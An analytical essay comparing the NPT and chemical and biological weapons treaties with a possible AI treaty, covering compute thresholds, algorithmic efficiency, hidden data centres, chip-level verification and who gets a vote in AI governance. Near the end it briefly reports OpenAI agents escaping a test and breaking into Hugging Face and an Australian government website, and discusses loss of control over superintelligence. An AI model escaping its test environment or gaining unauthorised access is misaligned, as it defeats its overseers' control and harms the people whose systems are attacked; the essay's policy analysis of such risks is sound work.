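Suppose 100 states could join the treaty. Eighty have no interest in nuclear weapons, and all of them join. Of the 20 that are tempted, ten join and ten stay out, and half of each group start a weapons programme. Then 5 of the 90 members start a programme, or about 6 per cent, compared with 5 of the 10 outsiders, or 50 per cent. The treaty looks very effective, although it changed nobody's behaviour. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to compare tempted members with tempted outsiders, but nobody can observe temptation directly.

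Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016). They estimated how inclined each state was to accept treaty commitments and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons.

This is the best statistical evidence that the NPT works, but a state's general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect stand-in for not wanting a bomb. Norway and Iraq both joined early, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The study also measures the effect of the whole treaty. Every member accepted the right in Article IV together with safeguards and the ban on weapons, so comparing members with outsiders cannot show what the right alone contributed.

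### Chemicals and germs

The other two treaties are a useful comparison because they make nearly the same promise but have very different inspections. In Article X of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, as in the NPT, the parties promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention repeats this promise and also bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. It also requires them to review their national rules on that trade.

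Developing countries have used these articles to criticise the Australia Group, in which mostly Western governments coordinate export controls on chemicals, germs and the equipment for handling them. The group began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with Western supplies in its war with Iran. Iran, later one of the group's most persistent critics, argues that treaty members that accept inspections should not also face controls set by an exclusive group of supplier countries.

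The exporting countries have weakened their own position. In August 1992, while governments were finishing the chemical convention, the Australia Group's members promised to review their export controls with the aim of removing them for parties that complied fully, but they then kept the controls. They defend this on the grounds that some parties do not comply. Syria, for example, joined in 2013, promised to destroy its chemical weapons and went on using them. That justifies controls on Syria and on countries that might supply it, but it is a weaker reason to keep controls on parties that have complied.

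The Nuclear Suppliers Group is in the same dispute with many of the same countries. The group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its guidelines are stricter than the treaty requires, especially on enrichment. Goodman replies to critics that controls make cooperation easier by reassuring sellers, and he finds little evidence that they have infringed anyone's rights. He is a retired official of the leading supplier, but the treaty's text supports him, since Article IV does not forbid such controls.

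Inspections explain the treaties' results better than the wording about exchange does. The chemical convention's inspectors visit industrial plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The biological convention has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists did not need the promise of exchange to do this, and removing the promise would not have exposed them.

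Still, arguments about technology exchange can make inspections harder to agree on. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to check compliance with the biological convention, and some developing countries wanted it to limit export controls too. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It objected mainly that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets, but also that the protocol could undermine export controls. The parties still consider compliance and cooperation together, in a working group they set up in 2022.

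### Leaving the NPT

Under Article X of the NPT, a state judges for itself whether extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject justify its withdrawal. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events in that notice, but nobody has to approve the explanation. The notice period gives the Council time to respond, although any permanent member can block action.

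North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, after the Soviet Union made joining a condition of supplying power reactors. It admitted inspectors only in 1992, and they found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil.

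That agreement broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of its notice ten years earlier. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council demanded that it return to the treaty.

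The episode exposed a gap between Articles IV and X. A state can use its membership to acquire reactors, materials and trained engineers, and then leave with all of them. Its safeguards agreement under the NPT normally ends when its membership does. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to make the right to demand their goods back if the buyer withdraws a condition of sale. Even with that right, a supplier could not take back what the buyer's engineers had learned.

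### Whether the right drew states in

The best evidence that the wording matters is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans nuclear weapons for all its members, and its preamble repeats the phrase about an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy. Many anti-nuclear campaigners opposed including the phrase, because commercial plants make materials that a state could use in a weapon. Futter and Samuel (2023), in *Accommodating Nutopia*, argue that the treaty could not have succeeded without it. Most signatories are developing countries that hope to benefit from nuclear technology, and Futter and Samuel think many of them would not have signed a treaty that threatened their access to it. Without those countries, the treaty would have struggled to reach the 50 members it needed to take effect.

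This is a plausible judgement about what governments would have done, but it is untested, because nobody tried to pass the treaty without the phrase. But the phrase only reassured these countries that signing would not take away a freedom they already had. It gave them nothing new, and the other signatories conceded very little by accepting it.

Technology itself was a stronger inducement when suppliers made it conditional on joining the NPT. The Soviet Union got North Korea to join this way, and Canada did the same with South Korea, which ratified in 1975 to get a Canadian reactor. In both cases joining was a condition of a particular sale, and the buyer could not have claimed the reactor as a right. The general assistance that Article IV promises has been much smaller. Goodman reports that the IAEA's annual spending on it rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50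 per cent more than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. That is about $1 million for each of the roughly 150 countries the agency helps, which is useful for a cancer clinic but not enough to persuade any government to give up a serious weapons programme.

The right has also weakened control, though less than its critics think. Iran did not need Article IV to enrich, because without it Iran would still have been free to do anything the treaty didn't forbid. But the article let Iran argue that each demand to stop was an attack on every developing country's rights, and many of those countries sympathised. Futter and Samuel make a similar point about inspections, saying that many developing countries would also have refused to sign the 2017 treaty if it had required much stricter safeguards.

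On balance, the right to peaceful nuclear energy reassured states enough to help bring them into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but made it harder to tighten the rules after they joined. The technology that suppliers handed over was a larger danger than the right itself, especially where it let a country make its own bomb material. The treaty's negotiators could have reduced both problems in 1968 by specifying which activities the right covered and what a state would lose by breaking its safeguards agreement, but several of the countries they wanted as members would probably have refused to sign.

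## Where AI differs from the technologies those treaties govern

An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear bargain would recognise every state's right to peaceful AI and forbid the dangerous kind, but that bargain depends on physical facts about uranium and plutonium that have no close equivalent in AI. The differences would make compliance harder to check and the right itself hard to define.

### Telling peaceful uses from military ones

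To detect diversion to weapons, IAEA inspectors measure and seal a country's declared nuclear material and compare the results with its records. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to hide a diversion, such as replacing missing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. A country that diverts uranium to a bomb needs such methods because the uranium is then missing from its declared stock.

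A government can turn a civilian AI model to military use without moving any material or equipment. The same model can summarise patient records and then intercepted messages on the same chips, and the switch takes only as long as typing a different request. By contrast, the IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into metal parts for a bomb takes three to twelve months, which gives inspectors time to notice.

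Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some dual-use technologies are hard to control through arms agreements. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and economies use the technology. If the uses look alike, an agreement needs intrusive inspections. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will learn about many others, so governments don't want to admit them. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these problems a "dead zone", where states almost never reach agreements.

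Nuclear technology is dual-use, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But inspecting the plant reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries, so governments could accept inspectors. With anti-satellite weapons, both dual use and inspection were problems by the 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban on them, because spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much.

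Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. That is a stronger objection to a treaty that permits civilian AI and forbids military AI than to a limit on how much computing anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would not need to know what the model was for, but they would still have to enter data centres that may also serve banks and armies, so the secrecy problem would remain. The limit would also apply to peaceful projects, so it would take away part of the right that the nuclear bargain leaves in place.

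The NPT mainly distinguishes nuclear explosives from other uses of nuclear technology, rather than military uses from civilian ones. It forbids most members to make nuclear explosives, but they may put reactors in submarines, and their safeguards agreements let them withdraw nuclear material from inspection for that purpose. An AI treaty could likewise allow much military AI and forbid only a few dangerous capabilities.

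Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, for example by agreeing not to attack hospitals with AI. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), the law professor Ashley Deeks reaches a similar view about AI in national-security decisions. She calls approaches built on nuclear analogies "deeply flawed" and expects small groups of like-minded states to develop their own norms, as they have for cyber operations. Rules on behaviour would leave every state free to build what it liked, but as Vaynman and Volpe concede, states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards may be acceptable when the violation is an attack on a bank, but not when it involves a system that nobody can shut down.

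### Danger from the civilian product

Civilian reactors can also harm other countries, though the NPT doesn't regulate reactor accidents. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and governments responded with the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. It leaves each state responsible for its own reactors and relies on members to review one another's reports. Governments could accept such a mild treaty because even the worst reactor accident does far less damage than a nuclear war.

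A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would be equally dangerous whether they had trained it to cure cancer or to win wars. Campaigners for a ban therefore can't accept a right to AI "for peaceful purposes", because that right would cover the projects they fear.

The NPT is a precedent for recognising an inalienable right to peaceful use of a technology while banning one civilian product entirely. It forbade its non-nuclear members to make nuclear explosives for any purpose, even to dig canals, as Brazil and India wanted to do.

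When the NPT was signed in 1968, everyone agreed that a nuclear device built to dig canals could also destroy a city, whereas AI developers disagree about whether they could control a superintelligence. The NPT also let the five nuclear powers keep their devices. An AI treaty with a similar exception would leave much of the danger in place, because a system that escaped from an American laboratory could do as much harm as one that escaped from a Brazilian laboratory.

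### Kilograms and floating-point operations

Nuclear inspectors work with fixed amounts. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to at least 20 per cent).

Experts dispute these figures. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and that adopting this figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kilogram. But the quantities for enriched uranium have stayed the same since 1980.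 Better bomb designs can use somewhat less material, but physics limits how much less.

AI treaties would probably set limits on the amount of computing used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that four detailed proposals would ban training above a set level, which varies a thousandfold among them, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets a level of 10^25 FLOP, but developers who exceed it face additional duties rather than a ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators rely on developers to report their own figures. Unlike a quantity of plutonium, which an inspector can weigh, the amount of computing used in training can't be determined from the finished model.

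The larger problem is that the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better methods. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency triples every year. After three years, it would need 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty that set its limit just below 10^26 FLOP would by then allow anyone to build the system it was meant to prevent.

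Nobody knows how fast AI algorithms are improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of a roughly three- to fourfold improvement per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that gives two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about sixfold, and about ninefold by another method, with a range from 3 to 40. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its estimate on the models that match a given level of performance with the least training compute.

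| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

The highest estimate partly reflects a method available to developers who are catching up, who can save a great deal of computing by training a small model on a larger one's answers. Most lower estimates leave this out. In the discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, one critic thought 60 was too high but 3 was too low for catching up. The higher rates matter for a treaty meant to stop countries from reproducing existing models, but they matter less for superintelligence, because nobody has a superintelligent model to copy.

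Efficiency may also improve more slowly for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an estimated 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 FLOP. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about hobbyists, but such runs are a hundred million times smaller than the lowest limit in the proposals. The research group Epoch AI considers estimates in this field very uncertain, but writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that almost all the evidence points to very fast improvement, partly through better data.

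The computing used to train the largest models is meanwhile growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Regulators therefore have to keep raising the threshold if they want to cover only the leading models, but have to keep lowering it if they want to prevent a particular dangerous capability. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would serve the first aim.

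A falling limit would also change what states were agreeing to. The 2015 deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, which would have meant the same thing in the limit's last year as in its first. A country that accepted a right to train models up to 10^25 FLOP might find that the limit had fallen to 3.7 × 10^23 three years later, before it had trained anything. It might still be able to build equally good models, because its methods would have improved too. But the treaty could not guarantee it a fixed amount of computing, so its right would depend on who could change the limit.

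### Copies and companies

An inventory can reveal the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium, but not the copying of a model's weights, because the original stays in place. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Switzerland's larger Apertus model take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

A supplier can share an AI model and still keep its own copy, which makes a right to use AI easier to honour. But copying also makes it harder to attach conditions to that right. A supplier of reactor fuel can check whether all of it has been returned, while a recipient that returns a model may have kept another copy.

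Limits on building AI models are also weaker because the models can be copied. A country that obtains one nuclear weapon still needs more plutonium to make a second. But once anyone has trained a forbidden model, other governments could steal it and run it with far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. A treaty would therefore have to cover possessing and protecting such models as well as training them, and a right to train a model would not include a right to keep it.

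Most developers of advanced AI are private companies, which complicates the idea of a *state's* right to develop it. A treaty right protects a state against other states, but does not entitle its companies to build whatever they like. The American government could forbid a company to train a model without violating any state's right to develop AI.

Private ownership doesn't rule out inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to apply its prohibitions to people and companies on their territory, and its inspectors visit commercial plants. Companies also keep sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But a company can train its models abroad. If an American company used a data centre in the Gulf, a treaty with national limits would have to specify which country's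 limit the training counted towards.

### Chips, electricity and hidden data centres

Large AI projects do resemble uranium enrichment in needing specialised equipment that few companies can make. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory, and that governments could stop production if tracking failed.

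AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible at present. Pakistan and Iran, by contrast, built their own centrifuges with smuggled designs and parts. If states have only a liberty to develop advanced AI, and no right to be supplied with chips, a handful of suppliers could make that liberty worthless by refusing to sell.

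Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Governments might detect more sites by combining satellite images with spies, whistleblowers and electricity records, but a government hiding a data centre would take precautions against these too. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out.

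This matters more as the computing needed for a given capability falls, as it does in the earlier example. Suppose each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. If efficiency triples every year, the same capability will need only 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, which the site could complete in about three and a half months. A site too small for inspectors to find would then be large enough to matter, even if they were as good at finding data centres as before.

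A treaty could try to slow this down by restricting research into better methods, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) shows how hard such restrictions would be to enforce. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind two major models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Testing a method at large scale takes more computing power, so inspectors would be more likely to detect it.

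Restricting research would also depart further from the NPT's bargain than limiting training would, because Article IV expressly protects research. Scher estimates informally that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Even if he is right, scientists in every member country would lose a freedom that nuclear physicists kept.

### Inspecting without learning too much

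Researchers are trying to make AI inspections less revealing, which could help get AI out of the dead zone. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), examine ways to check limits on training, and Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), propose six layers of checks. They borrow from the IAEA the idea that inspectors must establish that a country's declaration is both correct and complete.

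Some of the tools already work when the operator cooperates. Ansari, who assessed 20 kinds of hardware checks, reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as electricity use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested this software against an operator who disguises the training. Cloud companies' billing records are also available now, but they don't cover a government's own data centres.

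The tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. A meter built into each chip could count the chip's operations and stop it at a limit. One design would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, but there is no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If efficiency tripled every year in the meantime, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 400 to 6,600.

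Measuring from outside the chip may be quicker, and it does not require one country to trust another's processors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether the current flowing into a chip can confirm what the operator says the chip is doing. The experiments used an Nvidia H200 and included training hidden among the ordinary work of answering users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole group of chips and the outside world, so that treaty members would not need to agree on a chip they all trusted.

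If such methods prove reliable, a government could show that it was obeying a limit without handing over its weights or its users' data. That would considerably weaken Vaynman and Volpe's objection for declared data centres, but would not help inspectors find undeclared ones. Where the checks are inconclusive, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch off the chips. A state's right to use its own data centre would then depend on its ability to prove what it was doing there.

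### Forbidding a purpose instead of a product

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's "general purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. For example, factories may use phosgene to make plastics, but armies may not use it to kill soldiers, as they did in the First World War.

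A rule based on purpose does not go out of date when someone invents a new weapon. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. This was still illegal, because the convention forbids poisoning people with any chemical. An AI treaty could similarly forbid developing or using a model to design nerve agents, however little computing the model needed. Such a rule would suit governments that want to regulate uses instead of technology, such as India, which told the United Nations it wanted this. It would also leave Barbados free to train a model for its schools.

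The rule suits AI better than nuclear accounting does when the danger is deliberate misuse. But it requires inspectors to judge intentions, and the quantity of a chemical helps them do that. A company that stores tonnes of phosgene but makes no plastics would have to explain why it needs so much. If a company has an unusually capable general-purpose model, it can truthfully say that greater capability makes the model more useful for almost everything.

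Inspecting private industry has also been sensitive even for chemicals, which are common in the economy but have only a narrow military role. Vaynman and Volpe write that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but according to Scher no member has ever used this right. AI companies would have at least as many secrets to protect, and their customers would often include their countries' armed forces.

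Neither a rule based on purpose nor a right to peaceful use guards against loss of control, because a builder with only good intentions can still lose control of an AI. The convention has a stricter rule that fits this danger better. For the most dangerous listed chemicals, including nerve agents such as sarin, it permits only research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective uses, and no country may have more than one tonne of them in total. As Wasil and colleagues note, the ban leaves room for limited medical and research work.

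An AI treaty could combine the two rules. States would keep a right to develop most AI for any purpose the treaty did not forbid, but a short list of capabilities would be banned or reserved for closely supervised projects, whatever their purpose. The members would have to update the list quickly. Novichok agents were not formally on the convention's list until 27 months after the Salisbury attack, but the delay did little harm because the rule by purpose already covered them. That rule would not cover a dangerous AI system built for peaceful reasons. If efficiency tripled each year, the computing needed to build such a system would fall by a factor of about 12 over a similar delay.

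## Whether a seat in AI governance depends on a right to build

If an AI treaty banned certain capabilities, its members would have to decide which ones. A government could claim a vote because it has a right to build advanced AI and is agreeing to limit it, because it has the power to build such AI or obstruct others, because all sovereign states are equal, or because its people would suffer if something went wrong. The reasons members accept would affect which countries get a seat and how they share the votes.

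### Four grounds for a seat

| Ground | Who is in | Who is out | How votes are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to build | Every state, if all have the right | Nobody, unless the right counts only for states able to use it | Each state decides whether to accept limits on itself |
| Power to build or obstruct | The United States, China and the makers of chips and chip machinery | Most countries | By strength, such as a share of the world's computing |
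| Equal sovereignty | Every recognised state | Taiwan, and all companies | One vote each |
| Exposure to the risk | Every country the harm could reach | Nobody, if the danger is global | By population |

A right to build is a weak basis for a small country's seat in AI governance. Barbados is free to train its own models unless it agrees to a limit, but it has more to fear from systems that other countries train, and its freedom gives it no say over those. A right to build also can't be the basis for a seat if, as the campaigners argue, no state may build superintelligence. States would then have no such right to give up, but someone would still have to run the ban. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to chemical weapons, yet each has one vote in the conference that oversees the treaty.

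If votes followed power, they might match each country's share of the world's AI computing. The United States, with about 75 per cent, could then pass anything on its own, even under a two-thirds majority rule. The Netherlands would get almost no votes, even though ASML's hold on chip-making machinery gives it real power to obstruct, because that kind of power is hard to convert into a number of votes.

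International organisations often give every member an equal vote. The League of Nations did so in its Assembly (Knowledge Ecology International, *Voting rights in treaties*, 2024), and the UN General Assembly does the same. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as many votes there as India, with more than 1.4 billion. In principle, states with about 8 per cent of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority.

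The argument from exposure is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that this principle, applied consistently, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. That result is much easier to accept for a technology that might kill everyone than for a town's parking rules.

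However, if every person is equally exposed, votes should be proportional to population. Barbados has about 280,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people, so it would get 0.003 per cent of the votes. If each of 193 states has one vote, it gets 0.5 per cent, about 150 times as much. A small country therefore has good reason to cite its exposure when it asks for a seat, but to rely on its sovereignty when it asks for votes.

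### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

The UN's new bodies on AI come closest to including every state. Guterres said in *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, that technology that will shape humanity's future cannot be left to a handful of countries or companies, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He was referring to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had first met that month in Geneva. The General Assembly had created it in August 2025, along with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

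All UN members can attend the Dialogue, regardless of their ability to build advanced AI. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, so no government has a seat on it. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, voted against the appointments along with Paraguay, but it had only one vote, like every other member.

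It did not lose much, because neither body can bind anyone. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs, the panel's reports cannot prescribe policy, and neither body has a mandate to cover military AI. The United States wants to keep such talks weak. Kratsios warned the Security Council in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

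Universal membership still has some practical value. That same month the panel published a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test and attacked Hugging Face. A government with no AI laboratory and few experts of its own could use the account to learn what had happened without relying on OpenAI or the US government.

### What developing countries asked for

The NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that September mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Many leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America wanted a larger part in writing the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or "recipients of standards and norms that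 they did not adequately participate in shaping" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026).

Wagner's complaint about being mere users concerns who builds AI, but her complaint about standards concerns who governs it and would be just as strong if Congo never trained a model. The complaint about standards rests on equal sovereignty, since a state that has to live under rules should help make them. Even if no country has to obey a treaty it has not signed, a country that imports AI also imports decisions that foreign regulators and developers have made about it, such as which requests a model will refuse.

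Wagner appealed to fairness, saying that new technologies must not reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades. She could have argued from power instead, because Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and in 2025 suspended exports to push up the price. She spoke for Congo on the Security Council, to which the General Assembly had elected it for 2026 and 2027 even though it had no AI industry.

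Other leaders based their case for a say more on their countries' exposure to AI's effects. The prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and displace workers, The Straits Times reports. Guterres compared AI with climate change and said that developing countries should have an equal voice in both. Climate policy offers a precedent for giving exposed countries a seat. The fund that governments set up in 2022 to help countries with climate damage reserves two of the 26 seats on its board for small island states, which produce hardly any of the world's emissions. But the fund only distributes money, and the islands' exposure has not given them a vote on how much other countries emit.

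### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, which it presents as an answer to these demands. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), including 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Xi called it a response to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, among them Iran, Vietnam and Dominica, signed at the end of July. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to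 ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

The agreement gives members a say through a council. The Greek law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) explains that under Article 7 the council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could carry a decision. A group without China or Russia could therefore outvote both.

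China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the agreement's principles and aims include following the purposes of the UN Charter, sharing benefits, and keeping AI development safe and fair. The Russian news agency Tatar-inform also lists wider access to AI technology and services. Neither account mentions a right to develop AI, although China claims such a right elsewhere. Countries evidently did not need to develop AI to join.

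Most members of the World AI Cooperation Organization do not build advanced AI. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Lesotho, Laos and Zambia among them, and its list fits Reuters' count by region. China is the only member that trains leading models. One of the best known is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* rates as equal to the top American models. That rating is generous, but no other member has a model close to Kimi K3. Russia's Sber and Yandex train their own large models, which are well behind the frontier.

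Equal votes will not make the members equally influential. China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and pays for much of the training that other members hope to receive. Lesotho has gained a real seat, but how much its vote matters depends on the council's powers, which are uncertain. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) noted in August that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership and governance. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have not joined, so the members have little influence over the supply of advanced chips.

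### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China are the only members of their AI talks, and they are there because of their power. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well, and he wanted them to discuss rules that would apply globally (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). This appeal to capability in addressing Washington differs from the argument from equality that China makes to developing countries.

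The agenda is narrower than Wang's remark suggests. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

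Even a warning channel needs considerable preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

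Two countries can warn each other without anyone's permission, but the incidents of 2026 also affected third countries. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, Australia was the country that most needed to know, and a warning sent between Washington and Beijing would not have reached it.

In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any country that its nuclear accident may physically affect. This duty applies whether or not the affected country has reactors of its own. A similar convention for AI would give countries exposed to an AI accident a claim-right to a warning, but not a vote on what others build.

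### India's exemption and North Korea's isolation

India's experience with nuclear weapons is the best evidence that building a technology gives a state more influence than asking for a seat. The Nuclear Suppliers Group normally refused sales to countries that kept any nuclear facilities outside safeguards. In September 2008 it made an exception for India, which had never joined the NPT. In return, India placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand agreed only after heavy American lobbying.

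India therefore ended up with both bombs and imported reactors, while countries that had signed the NPT got only the reactors. A government considering a frontier AI programme might conclude that it should build first and negotiate afterwards.

This conclusion doesn't account for the 34 years after India's first test during which most suppliers cut it off. It also doesn't account for Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons outside the same treaty and asked for a similar exemption but didn't get one. India needed an exemption because of its weapons, but they explain less well why it got one. Pakistan's leading weapons scientist had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, while India had a better record, a much larger market and an American government that wanted a partner against China.

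The exemption lets India buy nuclear goods under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules but does not give it a vote on those rules. India applied to join the group in 2016, and China has blocked its application on the grounds that members should belong to the NPT.

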